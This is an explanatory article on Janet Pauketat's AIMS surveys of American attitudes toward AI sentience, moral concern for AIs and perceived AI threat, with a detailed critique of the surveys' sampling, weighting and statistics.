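# Janet Pauketat's surveys of public attitudes on AI sentience and the moral treatment of AIs

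## Who is Janet Pauketat, and how does the AIMS survey work?

Janet Pauketat is a social psychologist and research fellow at the Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit. She leads the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which has tracked US adults' views since 2021 on whether AIs that can feel exist or could exist, how people should treat them, and how much danger AIs in general pose. She does most of her work on the subject with co-authors, chiefly Jacy Reese Anthis and Ali Ladak.

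The AIMS survey measures public opinion, so it cannot settle whether a given AI is sentient, and the researchers don't use it for that. They want to know how people would treat a sentient AI. Psychologists call the set of beings to whom a person gives moral consideration the person's "moral circle". Giving a being moral consideration means treating its interests as mattering for their own sake. Someone might put family at the centre of the circle, dogs further out and chickens outside it. Pauketat and her colleagues use AIMS to study where people place AIs.

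### From threatened groups to sentient machines

Pauketat earned a Master of Research at the University of St Andrews and a PhD in psychological and brain sciences at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). She then studied collective emotions in social movements as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, according to the Sentience Institute's *Janet Pauketat* page. She completed her doctorate in 2017, according to her former laboratory, the UCSB Social Evaluations and Emotions Lab.

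Pauketat's early research was about human groups that feel threatened by other human groups. In *Group-based meta-emotion and emotion responses to intergroup threat*, Pauketat, Mackie and Tausch (2020) ran two experiments on how religious people react to anti-religious hostility. In the first, 341 British and Latinx/Hispanic participants read either a statement that threatened religious groups or a harmless one. The second used real anti-religious campaigns and American participants. Threat raised negative emotions, and it seemed to do so partly through "meta-emotion", a belief about what the other group feels towards one's own. For example, a believer who senses contempt in a blog post might get angry in return.

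In August 2021, a few months before the first survey, Pauketat published *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021), which in effect set out the survey's research programme. In it she reviewed how psychologists study the moral inclusion of other people and of animals, and argued that they should extend this work to AIs. Some of their tools carry over easily. On one standard scale, for example, people place a co-worker, a chimpanzee or a coral reef in circles of moral concern, and researchers could add a robot. She also wanted more work on a newer idea called substratism, which is prejudice against beings because they are made of non-biological material. She likened it to speciesism, the ranking of beings by species. Researchers had already run many experiments on how people trust, obey or bully existing robots, but very few had looked at AIs that might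 one day be sentient.

### What to call them

Three months later, Pauketat (2021) published *The Terminology of Artificial Sentience*, which sorted the competing terms into four loose groups. These were terms for an entity's role ("machine", "agent"), its material ("artificial", "synthetic", "digital") and its psychological features ("intelligence", "autonomous", "friendly"), plus ready-made combinations such as "friendly AI" and "moral machine". She worried that if researchers and respondents mean different things by a word, nobody can tell what the answers mean, and policymakers can't write rules that use it.

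She recommended "artificial sentience" as the general term because "artificial" is more common in the relevant contexts than "synthetic" or "digital", and "sentience" emphasizes the entities that, in her view, deserve moral consideration. "Consciousness" has too many competing definitions, and "friendly" covers only one aspect of behaviour. She didn't insist on a single term for every purpose, and she granted in a note that "non-biological sentience" might draw less attention to what the being is made of.

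Even Pauketat follows the recommendation only partly in her own writing. Her *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mostly uses "digital minds" for digital systems that appear to have faculties such as reasoning, emotion and agency. Survey respondents mostly see the plainer term "robots/AIs". The older phrase, "artificial sentience", remains in the names of several AIMS measures, abbreviated as "AS".

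### An institute with a cause

The Sentience Institute has a stake in the questions it surveys. In the August 2021 post, Pauketat wrote that its staff work on the principle that "moral circle expansion is a key strategy for reducing s-risks", where s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The reasoning is that sentient AIs could one day exist in vast numbers, and could suffer on a vast scale if people give them too little moral consideration. A team with that aim might see what it hopes to see in its data, so it matters how the team limits its own freedom to do so.

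The researchers preregistered the AIMS survey, filing their hypotheses and methods publicly in advance so that nobody could quietly change them after seeing the results. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that they filed the preregistration in October 2021 and amended it that December because of a change in sampling. Pauketat (2022) writes in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that they had trouble recruiting some categories of people and raised the target sample size to compensate.

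Anyone can download the answers to the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* and rerun the analysis. According to the survey's page, the Sentience Institute awards its own Open Data badge to an article when the data are public and an outsider has enough information to reproduce the results. The institute doesn't fully replicate the results before awarding the badge.

As a third, less common safeguard, the researchers published their predictions before collecting any answers, giving ranges they expected to be right 80% of the time. (Four people made predictions, but the main report shows only two people's ranges because the other two had used a narrower definition of "agreement".) Publishing predictions first makes it hard to claim afterwards that a result was obvious. It also shows where the results surprised the team, mostly because the public gave AIs more moral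 consideration than the team expected.

These are good practices, better than those of most opinion polls. But they apply to the analysis, and the team still chooses which questions to ask and how to word them. Preregistration doesn't keep a question from being leading.

### How a wave works

The team recruits through Ipsos, a market research company, and other firms that keep online panels of people willing to answer surveys, rather than drawing names at random from the population. Ipsos fills quotas for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income so that the sample roughly matches the country on those traits.

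The questionnaire defines "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, now or in the future, and gives robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs as examples. This definition is so broad that one respondent may picture a robot vacuum cleaner and another an uploaded person. The questionnaire describes a sentient being as one that can have good and bad experiences, for example by feeling happy or by suffering. The 2021 questionnaire did not define "moral circle" or "welfare", and Pauketat and colleagues concede that some people may have misunderstood both terms.

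In that first wave, respondents began with questions on the moral consideration of AIs and on AIs' place in society, in random order. They then made forecasts about the future, and finally answered questions on animals and the environment, psychological tendencies and demographics.

Quotas never fill perfectly, so the team then weights the answers to match census figures, using a method called raking. The software adjusts each respondent's weight until the sample matches the census on age, then does the same for gender, region and three other characteristics. Each adjustment disturbs the earlier ones, so the software repeats the cycle until all six match. A respondent from a group underrepresented in the sample ends up counting as more than one person.

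Weighting has a cost, because a sample in which some people count for more than others carries less information than its size suggests. For 2021 the penalty (the "design effect") was 1.308. Dividing 1,232 respondents by 1.308 gives an effective sample of 942. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage near one half is then

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 942) ≈ 0.032,

or about 3.2 percentage points either way. The raw 1,232 would have given 2.8.

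That formula assumes random sampling, which the survey doesn't use. It accounts for chance variation in who is sampled, but not for differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't. Matching a sample to the population on demographics does not guarantee that their attitudes match. In 2024 the team compared its usual sample with one from the recruitment platform Prolific, and the two differed on most questions even after weighting. So 3.2 points is best read as the minimum uncertainty.

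### The waves so far

The first wave ran in November and December 2021. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) report the second in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. It surveyed 1,169 people in April and May 2023, some months after the release of ChatGPT. The team kept the method the same, except that they swapped two answer codes in the question asking respondents to guess how many years away sentient AI was. In 2021, respondents had typed 0 for "never" and -1 for "already here".

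A one-time supplement, given to 1,099 people from May to July 2023, had different questions, mostly about AI safety. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis describe it in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023). They dropped the word "sentient" from some of the questions they borrowed from the main survey, so the answers to those questions are not directly comparable with the main survey's.

The third main wave, in November and December 2024, also had 1,099 respondents, by coincidence. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis reported on it in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, published in February 2026. Recruitment had improved by the third wave. The effective samples were 1,109 in the second main wave and 1,023 in the third, so weighting reduced precision very little in either. Pauketat mentions a further wave and another supplement in 2025, but no results from them appear to be public as of December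 2026.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) calls AIMS "longitudinal", which could mislead because many longitudinal studies survey the same people repeatedly, while AIMS uses a new sample for each wave. AIMS can therefore show that opinion changed across the public as a whole, but not who changed their mind, or whether the people who became more afraid of AI are the same people who lost sympathy for it.

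Comparing two fresh samples also means adding up two lots of sampling error. For a percentage near one half, the margin on the difference between the first two main waves is

1.96 × √(0.25/942 + 0.25/1,109) ≈ 0.043.

A shift of three points between 2021 and 2023 could easily be noise.

### Indices, and people with no opinion

Single questions are unreliable, since an odd word can swing the answers. So the team also averages or adds up related questions into indices. There were twelve in 2021, and these seven matter most:

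| Index | What it combines | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AS Caution | Support for global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids | 3 |
| Pro-AS Activism | Support for legal rights, welfare standards, campaigns and similar measures | 9 |
| AS Treatment | Whether sentient AIs deserve respect and a place in the moral circle, and whether harming them is wrong | 6 |
| Malevolence Protection | Protection of AIs from sadism and vengeful punishment, and opposition to blackmail by threats against them | 3 |
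| AI Moral Concern | Concern for 11 kinds of AI, from factory robots to exact digital copies of human brains | 11 |
| Mind Perception | Ratings from 0 to 100 of current AIs on emotions, feelings, analytical thinking and rationality | 4 |
| Perceived Threat | Whether AIs may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations | 3 |

The labels can be misleading. Only one of the three AS Caution questions is about sentient AI, and the other two are about altered humans. Mind Perception combines feeling and thinking in one measure, so it can rise just because people notice that AIs have become good at analysis. Despite Pauketat's background, the threat questions are adapted from research on environmental threats.

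Many respondents choose "no opinion" (an average of 18.3% across the Pro-AS Activism questions), and the published percentages leave them out. In 2021, 37.2% of respondents with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AIs. Pauketat reports that 14.5% chose "no opinion" on that question, so about 32% of all respondents supported those rights. The correction matters more for the proposed global ban on developing sentience in AIs because it reduces support to slightly less than half. The ban had 57.7% support among people with an opinion, but 16.9% had none, so about 48% of all respondents supported it.

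Both figures are correct, and polls commonly leave out the undecided, but here the undecided are unusually numerous. Pauketat and colleagues found that only 4% on average had no opinion on the questions about animals, against 17% on the treatment of sentient AIs. Many people apparently haven't made up their minds about beings they have never encountered or don't believe exist. The researchers included the "no opinion" option partly for respondents who think sentient AI is impossible.

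The indices handle people with no opinion differently. The agreement questions have six answers, three on each side, which the team scores 1 to 3 for disagreement and 5 to 7 for agreement. The team scores "No opinion" as 4, the midpoint. It keeps these respondents because dropping them would shrink the sample and could bias the estimates if people without opinions differ systematically from the rest. That is reasonable, but it treats "I don't know" and "this question makes no sense to me" as neutral answers.

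It also pulls every average towards the middle. If the people with an opinion average 5 and 18% of respondents have none, the index is 4.82. If half of the undecided later formed opinions, with the same split as everyone else's, the index would rise to 4.91, even though nobody who already had an opinion had changed it.

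## What do Americans say about AI sentience and the treatment of AIs?

Fewer than one in five Americans think that any existing AI is sentient, and the arrival of ChatGPT hardly changed that. In the spring 2023 wave of the AIMS survey, 18.8% said yes, 39.0% weren't sure and the other 42% said no. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that these answers had not changed significantly since 2021. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that 17% said yes, 38% weren't sure and 45% said no.

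About twice as many people are unsure whether any AI is already sentient as believe that one is. Just as many are unsure whether AI could ever be sentient. In 2024, 35% thought it possible, 25% thought it impossible and 40% didn't know. Younger adults are more likely to think some AI is already sentient. In 2023, 25.6% of those aged 18–35 said so, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 or older. Pauketat and colleagues report that only 10% of respondents to the 2023 supplement thought ChatGPT was sentient, so many of the people who believe some AI is sentient presumably have a different one in mind.

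A survey by researchers outside the Sentience Institute found similar views. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 US adults in May 2024 for probabilities instead of a yes or no. The median respondent put the chance that an AI already had subjective experience at 5%. The average was 16%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. "Subjective experience" is a little broader than sentience in the AIMS sense, since it covers perceiving things as well as feeling good or bad. The survey also included 582 AI researchers, whose median answer to the same question was 1%.

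### When people expect sentient AI

In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median guess was that sentient AI was five years away. That median excludes the 10% who said "never" and counts the 20% who said "already" as zero years. Without the "already" group, the median is ten years.

It is unclear whether the expected wait got shorter after 2021, because the team has published two different medians for that year. In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues give medians of ten years for 2021 and five for 2023, and say the drop isn't statistically significant. They also call it a three-year drop, which doesn't match those figures. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* the team gives a median of five years for both 2021 and 2023, but reports that the wait shortened significantly.

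The swapped answer codes could also have lowered the median between 2021 and 2023 even if nobody's beliefs had changed. In 2021, someone who thought sentient AI already existed might have typed 0 for "zero years away", but 0 was the code for "never", and the team left those answers out of the median. In 2023, 0 meant "already here", and those answers pulled the median down. There is some evidence that this happened, because the share answering "already" on this question changed significantly between the two waves, while answers to the plain question about whether any current AI is sentient did not change significantly.

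People also sound less certain when they give probabilities. AIMS respondents in 2023 put the chance of sentient AI within 100 years at 64% on average. Dreksler and colleagues got a similar average of 58% for 2100. But their median respondent gave only a 30% chance by 2034, which is hard to reconcile with a typical wait of five years. When the researchers asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the median was 2050. The format of the AIMS question probably explains much of the five-year figure. In the 2023 supplement, respondents also expected "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" in a median of five years each, and the team had not defined either term.

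### Minds and moral concern

Respondents rated AIs much higher for thinking than for feeling. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings of current AIs in 2023 were 67.1 for thinking analytically and 53.8 for being rational, but only 36.8 for experiencing emotions and 36.5 for having feelings. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, scored lower than AIs in general on all four in the supplement.

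Respondents to the supplement also rated ten other capacities. Pauketat and colleagues found that the answers fell into three clusters, one for thinking and getting on with people, one for pursuing one's own goals, and one for feeling. "Being friendly with humans" was in the same cluster as analytical thinking rather than the one for feeling, so people can apparently see a chatbot as friendly without thinking it has feelings.

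For moral concern, respondents used a slider from 1 ("less concern") to 5 ("more concern") for each of 11 kinds of AI. They also chose among seven pairs of circles, from separate to heavily overlapping, to show how connected each kind is to humans. These are the 2023 averages:

| Kind of AI | Moral concern (1–5) | Connection to humans (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact digital copies of human brains | 3.43 | 3.66 |
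| Human-like companion robots | 3.34 | 3.68 |
| Human-like retail robots | 3.11 | 3.36 |
| Animal-like companion robots | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Exact digital copies of animals | 3.07 | 3.20 |
| AI personal assistants | 3.02 | 3.75 |
| Complex language algorithms | 2.90 | 3.66 |
| Machine-like factory robots | 2.78 | 3.43 |
| Machine-like cleaning robots | 2.66 | 3.32 |
| Virtual avatars | 2.63 | 3.37 |
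| AI video game characters | 2.46 | 3.54 |

Resemblance to a human or an animal seems to matter most for concern. Personal assistants came first for connection but only sixth for concern, so familiarity isn't enough. "Complex language algorithms", the closest thing on the list to ChatGPT, ranked in the lower half. The ranking is more informative than the scores because the slider has no point that means "no concern at all".

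### From respect to rights

Support was lower for more demanding proposals. In 2023, among people with an opinion, 65.2% supported safeguards on scientific research to protect sentient AIs, 57.5% supported welfare standards, and 47.9% supported a global ban on using sentient AIs for labour without their consent. Fewer supported legal rights (37.7%) or would consider joining a demonstration (35.6%), and 39.4% of supplement respondents supported a "bill of rights". In the supplement, 67.9% also agreed that if a large language model developed the capacity to suffer, "we must ensure we don't cause unnecessary suffering", and 50.4% agreed that "we must respect their personhood".

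Dreksler and colleagues similarly found that civil and political rights were among the least popular proposals for AIs with subjective experience, while basic protections such as respect were more popular. On average, their respondents wanted to be about 62% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The median respondent put the chance that current systems have subjective experience at 5%.

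Americans also show less moral concern for AIs than for other nonhumans. In the 2023 AIMS wave, 90.8% agreed that animals deserve to be in the moral circle, 87.2% agreed that the environment does, and 44.6% agreed that sentient AIs do. Dreksler and colleagues likewise found much less support for protecting AIs with subjective experience than for protecting animals or the environment, and the level was closer to support for protecting businesses.

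However, people can agree with a statement about the moral circle without changing how they act. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 90% of respondents described themselves as meat-eaters. If nearly everyone includes animals in the moral circle and nearly everyone eats them, then the 44.6% for AIs is little evidence of what people would give up for a sentient machine.

### How surprising was this?

Pauketat and colleagues describe the moral concern as "surprisingly high", and several results exceeded the ranges they had predicted and published in advance. In 2021, 30.3% agreed that AI welfare ranks among the world's top social issues, compared with a prediction of 7–20%. The scores for emotions and feelings were also above the predicted ranges by 2023. The highest percentage, 87.6% against a prediction of 53–80%, agreed that it is wrong to blackmail people by threatening AIs they care about. But the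 victim of the blackmail is a person, so this result is weak evidence of concern for AIs.

The team underestimated the public on some memorable questions, but its predictions were not badly wrong overall. Results for only two of the nine general statements on moral concern fell outside the predicted ranges. Across the whole survey, about 80% of the ranges contained the result, as 80% ranges should.

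### Did concern rise after ChatGPT?

The team's publications differ on how much attitudes changed. In the 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 questions and indices and found significant changes in only nine. Moral concern rose significantly for one kind of AI, animal-like companion robots. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports significant increases in moral concern for ten of the 11 kinds, and in ratings on all four mind perception questions.

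Both analyses use the same data, so their results differ because of the statistics. Even if nothing had changed, 93 tests at the 0.05 level would produce about five false positives. Both analyses therefore apply a false discovery rate correction, which requires stronger evidence so that false positives should make up only a small share of the significant results. The later paper allows a share of 10%, which is fairly lenient. The 2023 report doesn't state its threshold.

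The threshold may not be the whole story. For "experiencing emotions", the later paper gives averages of 34.3 in 2021 and 36.8 in 2023, with standard errors of 0.864 and 0.919. A simple comparison gives

(36.8 − 34.3) / √(0.864² + 0.919²) ≈ 1.98,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. The paper prints a p-value below 0.001. The team ran a regression, which may have handled the survey weights differently, but on the simple comparison this is a borderline result. The rise in "thinking analytically" (from 62.7 to 67.1) is about four standard errors and looks solid either way.

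Agreement with general statements about sentient AIs didn't rise. The first two columns of figures below come from the main waves, and the last comes from the supplement, which left out the word "sentient".

| Statement | 2021, sentient AIs | 2023, sentient AIs | 2023, all AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They deserve respect | 74.9% | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| Damaging them without consent is wrong | 67.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
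| Support for welfare standards | 59.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| They belong in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Support for legal rights | 37.2% | 37.7% | 26.8% |

Four of the five fell between 2021 and 2023, though none of the changes was significant. So moral concern rose, at most, on the slider questions about particular kinds of AI.

The 2024 results make even that look temporary. The four mind perception questions average 45.5 in 2021 and 48.6 in 2023, and Pauketat and colleagues report 45.6 for 2024. Average moral concern for the 11 kinds of AI was 2.95 in 2023 and 2.94 in 2024. The 2024 figures are unweighted, but weighting made little difference in that wave. After another year and a half of chatbots, people were no more concerned about AIs and saw no more mind in them.

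### Does the word "sentient" matter?

Americans seem more supportive of protections for AIs when the AIs are described as sentient. Support for legal rights is 37.7% for sentient AIs and 26.8% for AIs in general, and the gap on physical damage is 19 points. Across the ten statements that the team presented in both forms, the gap ranged from 3 to 19 points.

However, the figures come from two surveys with different respondents, not from a randomised test. The main survey was openly about morality, while the supplement focused on risk and safety and asked the moral questions only after the safety ones. Thinking about whether AI will cause human extinction may have made the supplement's respondents less willing to give it rights.

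Questions with identical wording in both surveys show how much the setting might matter. In the 2021 main wave, 30.3% agreed that AI welfare is a top social issue, with no significant change by 2023, and 29.8% agreed in the supplement, so the setting apparently made no difference on that question. But support for three bans on sentience-related technologies was between 4 and 8 points higher in the supplement. A shift of that size could account for much of the 11-point gap on legal rights, but not for the 19-point gap on physical damage. The word probably does raise support, but measuring by how much would require a survey that randomly gives half its respondents each version.

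### The same questions, a different panel

The Prolific sample of 2024 had 1,510 people, and Pauketat and colleagues found that their answers differed significantly from those of the 1,099 Ipsos respondents on 82% of the questions. Prolific respondents were less inclined to believe in sentient AI (11% against 17%) and much more inclined to rule it out (64% against 45%). They also scored lower on all six indices that the team compared:

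| Index | Midpoint of scale | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Moral Concern | 3 | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Mind Perception | 50 | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| AS Treatment | 4 | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Pro-AS Activism | 4 | 3.81 | 3.58 |
| AS Caution | 4 | 4.82 | 4.51 |
| Perceived Threat | 4 | 4.72 | 4.47 |

The measured differences between Prolific and Ipsos respondents explain little of the gap in their answers. Prolific respondents were more educated, more liberal and less religious, and 64% of them had talked with a robot or AI, against 29% of the Ipsos sample. The team used a decomposition, a method that estimates how much of a gap would disappear if both samples had the same characteristics. For moral concern, the estimate was 4.3% of the gap. For AS Treatment, the gap ran in the opposite direction from what these characteristics would suggest. Prolific respondents should have scored higher than the Ipsos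 sample, partly because people with more exposure to AI tend to show more concern.

It's odd that one group is both less sympathetic to AIs and less afraid of them. One possible reason is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The bottom four indices consist of statements to agree or disagree with, and agreeing always raises the score. If Ipsos respondents agree more readily, they will appear both more caring and more frightened.

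The team's data contain some evidence that respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content. In the 2023 supplement, 71.0% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI down, and 36.7% agreed that they opposed it. The total is nearly 108%, so roughly 8% of people with an opinion agreed with both. Split evenly, that would add about four points to each figure. The effect may be larger on unfamiliar subjects such as the rights of sentient machines. The supplement's attention check wouldn't catch this habit, because it told respondents to choose "Agree".

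Acquiescence can't directly explain the largest gap, though. Moral Concern and Mind Perception use sliders, with no statement to agree with. Careless answering is a better candidate, since random slider positions average out near the midpoint, and the Ipsos averages are closer to the midpoint on both. But it would take an absurd amount of carelessness. Suppose that attentive Ipsos respondents had the same average concern as Prolific's 2.51, and that a share *p* answered at random, averaging 3. Then

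2.51 × (1 − *p*) + 3 × *p* = 2.94,

which gives a *p* of 0.88. Almost nine in ten Ipsos respondents would have to be clicking at random. If one in ten were, that would explain only about 0.05 of the 0.43-point gap. Carelessness would also pull Caution and Threat towards the midpoint, and on those two the Ipsos sample is further away.

Random clicking could matter more for rare beliefs. A person who picks at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure" has a one in three chance of answering yes. If 10% of the 2024 Ipsos sample did so, they would account for about 3.3 percentage points of the 17% who said they believe in sentient AI.

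Pauketat and colleagues conclude that Prolific may misestimate some attitudes, because the Ipsos sample matches the census more closely. But in their own decomposition, the measured demographics explain little of the gap between the samples, so matching the census on them is weak evidence that the Ipsos answers are more accurate. Both samples consist of people who signed up to take surveys. Only a third sample, drawn at random from the population, could show which is closer to the truth. The choice of panel also affects the results more than the passage of time does. It shifted average moral concern by 0.43 points, whereas concern for digital copies of human brains, the kind of AI people care about most, rose by 0.10 between 2021 and 2023.

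## How worried are Americans about AI, and does worry reduce moral concern?

Americans became more afraid of AI after ChatGPT's release, and their fear showed no sign of fading in 2024. Among people with an opinion, the share who agreed that AIs may be harmful to future generations rose from 69.2% in 2021 to 74.7% in spring 2023, and the share who thought AIs may harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. The increase in perceived threat was one of the few statistically significant changes Pauketat and colleagues found between the two waves. The Perceived Threat index averaged 4.52 out of 7 for the 2021 and 2023 waves combined (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025, *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*) and 4.72 in 2024.

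"May be harmful" is easy to agree with because it covers everything from phone scams to extinction. People also see more danger to others than to themselves. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of 218 studies by the think tank Brookings, describes a similar pattern for jobs, with more people worried about employment in general than about their own livelihoods.

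### Extinction, control and pace

In the 2023 supplement, which had blunter questions, 47.9% of people with an opinion agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same data and gives an average answer slightly on the side of disagreement, at 3.86 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

The research group AI Impacts criticizes this kind of question in *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of some 28 surveys that calls results on extinction and on the arrival of human-level AI "striking but misleading". The median respondent put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% in one survey and 15% in another, depending on how the pollsters framed the question. Fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. The review doesn't name AIMS, but the criticism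 applies to it. Many people will agree that AI is likely to kill everyone and then rank it below climate change and pandemics as a threat.

The supplement's timelines have the same problem. The median guess was only two years for "artificial general intelligence", another undefined term, compared with five years for both "human-level AI" and "superintelligence". The gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to how the terms sounded. AI Impacts points out that five years for human-level AI is hard to reconcile with other answers, since most people don't expect a machine to take their job soon.

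The answers on trust and pace are easier to interpret. According to the Sentience Institute, 48.9% of supplement respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. The institute's press release, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, adds that 23% trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits. It also reports that 27% trusted the creators of an AI to control "all current and future versions" of it, although a cautious engineer might also answer no to that question.

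### Pauses and slowdowns

In the supplement, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development after reading that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. Another version of the question replaced the leaders' warning with critics' argument that AI research could bring enormous benefits. Support was 65.9%, so the change of argument made little difference. Comparing the versions doesn't test for acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of the question, because agreeing meant supporting the pause in both.

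Most other polls in 2023 found less support, though one found more. AI Impacts lists three YouGov polls on a six-month pause, with 56%, 58% and 80% in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% in favour after showing people messages for and against. A poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found 49% in favour of a legally enforced pause. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every poll, but support varied too widely for any single figure to represent what Americans think.

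The supplement does contain one properly reversed pair. As the previous section described, 71.0% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI down, and 36.7% agreed that they opposed it. If the habit of agreeing inflates both figures equally, the best estimate of support is the average of the direct figure and the one implied by the reversed question:

(71.0 + (100 − 36.7)) / 2 ≈ 67%.

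The average scores also show that acquiescence exaggerates the demand for regulation but doesn't create it. On a scale from 1 to 7, a perfectly consistent person's ratings for support and opposition add up to 8. The averages that Bullock and colleagues report, 4.90 for support and 3.40 for opposition, add up to 8.30. Subtracting half of the excess from each leaves support at 4.75, still above the midpoint of 4.

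No such check exists for the bans. In the supplement, 63% supported banning general AI smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. Subtracting the same four points would still leave a majority in favour of each ban.

### The ban on sentient AI

The team has asked about a global ban on developing sentience in AIs in every survey so far, always in the same words:

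| Survey | Support among people with an opinion |
|---|---|
| Main wave, late 2021 | 57.7% |
| Main wave, spring 2023 | 61.5% |
| Supplement, mid-2023 | 69.5% |
| Main wave, late 2024 | 66% |
| Prolific comparison sample, late 2024 | 57% |

The eight-point jump between the two 2023 surveys, which were only weeks apart, probably comes from the supplement's focus on danger. Worry rose steadily across the three main waves, which are the fair comparison.

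The rise from 2021 to 2023 was not statistically significant. On a simple comparison of the percentages, using the effective sample sizes, it is

0.038 / √(0.577 × 0.423 / 942 + 0.615 × 0.385 / 1,109) ≈ 1.75

standard errors, narrowly short of the usual 1.96. Leaving out people with no opinion, as the percentages do, would lower it a little further. A test on average scores might do better because it takes account of how strongly people agree. But it would then have to survive the correction for 93 comparisons. In the standard version of that correction, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and each must be smaller than its rank divided by 93, times the share of false positives they are willing to accept. Nine results passed. A tenth would have needed a p-value below 10/93 × 0.05, or about 0.005, and even with a 10% share the limit would be only 0.011. So a result could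 pass the ordinary 0.05 test and still fail here.

The 2024 figure makes the trend much more convincing. Support was about eight points higher than in 2021, a difference of more than three standard errors even after excluding people who had no opinion.

It's less clear why supporters want the ban. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose proposal partly inspired the question, called for a moratorium until 2050 because sentient machines could suffer. Someone who agrees with him would support the ban to protect AIs, but would give the same answer as someone who wants to protect humans because they expect sentient machines to turn on their makers. The Sentience Institute suggests other motives, including a wish to keep sentience distinctly human and a preference for the status quo.

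The correlations suggest that people support bans on sentience-related technologies more often out of fear than to prevent suffering. In the first two main waves, Pauketat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between perceived threat and support for the bans. If most supporters were trying to prevent suffering, they should also care more than others about reducing unhappiness among future sentient AIs, but the correlation between support and that concern was −0.06. This is only indirect evidence about the ban on sentient AI, because two of the three bans in the index concern altered humans.

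### Do people who fear AI care less about it?

Pauketat and her colleagues suspect that the public's fear of AI competes with its moral concern for AI. In the supplement, they found two clusters of attitudes. People who saw AI as threatening also tended to want caution, see less mind in language models, trust AIs less and care less about how people treat them. The researchers worry that constant warnings about AI could make people less willing to protect sentient AIs later, and that habitually portraying AIs as villains could lead to both suffering and conflict.

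For an institute that wants to reduce the risks from AI as well as suffering among AIs, this would be an awkward result. But the correlations are small. These come from the 2,401 respondents to the first two main waves:

| | Perceived threat | Support for sentience-related bans |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing mind in current AIs | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Expecting a need for AI rights advocacy | −0.18 | −0.14 |
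| Expecting AI welfare to be an important issue | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Thinking it important to reduce AI unhappiness | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Threat and mind perception share about 2% of their variation ((−0.15)² = 0.0225), and the largest correlation in the table corresponds to only about 3%. Someone whose perceived threat is one standard deviation above average (1.68 points on the seven-point scale) would typically rate AIs' minds about 3.6 points lower out of 100. All of these correlations are statistically significant, but even a correlation of 0.04 is significant in a sample this large.

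The team has also overstated how consistent the pattern is. In their report on the supplement, they write that each wave of AIMS links more caution with less moral consideration, but in the 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues found that caution was not correlated with the moral consideration of sentient AIs. More cautious people only gave lower forecasts of how much AI welfare would matter in an imagined future and how much advocacy it would need.

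The changes over time don't show whether worry reduces moral concern either. Between 2021 and 2023, perceived threat rose and agreement with general statements about protecting sentient AIs fell, though not significantly, while concern for particular kinds of AI didn't fall. In 2024, the Ipsos sample was both more fearful and more sympathetic than the Prolific one, the opposite of what we'd expect if worry reduced concern. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, may be hiding part of a real trade-off by raising scores for both worry and moral concern. But it can't do much to hide the link with mind perception, which respondents rate on sliders, and that link is also weak.

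A correlation also can't show which attitude comes first. Fear might stop people from seeing a mind in a chatbot, or seeing a mind in it might make them less afraid. Or a general liking for technology might make people both less afraid of AI and more likely to see a mind in it. Pauketat and colleagues write that "experimental research testing causal pathways is needed". An experiment could have a random half of the participants read about the dangers of AI, then measure everyone's moral concern. Until someone does that, the trade-off is reasonable to worry about, but the evidence for it is thin, and it isn't a reason to keep quiet about the risks.

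### Fear, trust and regulation

Fear predicts what people want governments to do far better than it predicts moral concern. In a 2025 paper in *Public Performance & Management Review*, Bullock and colleagues used the supplement to predict support for slowing AI down and for bans. Demographics alone explained 6–8% of the variation in the answers. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

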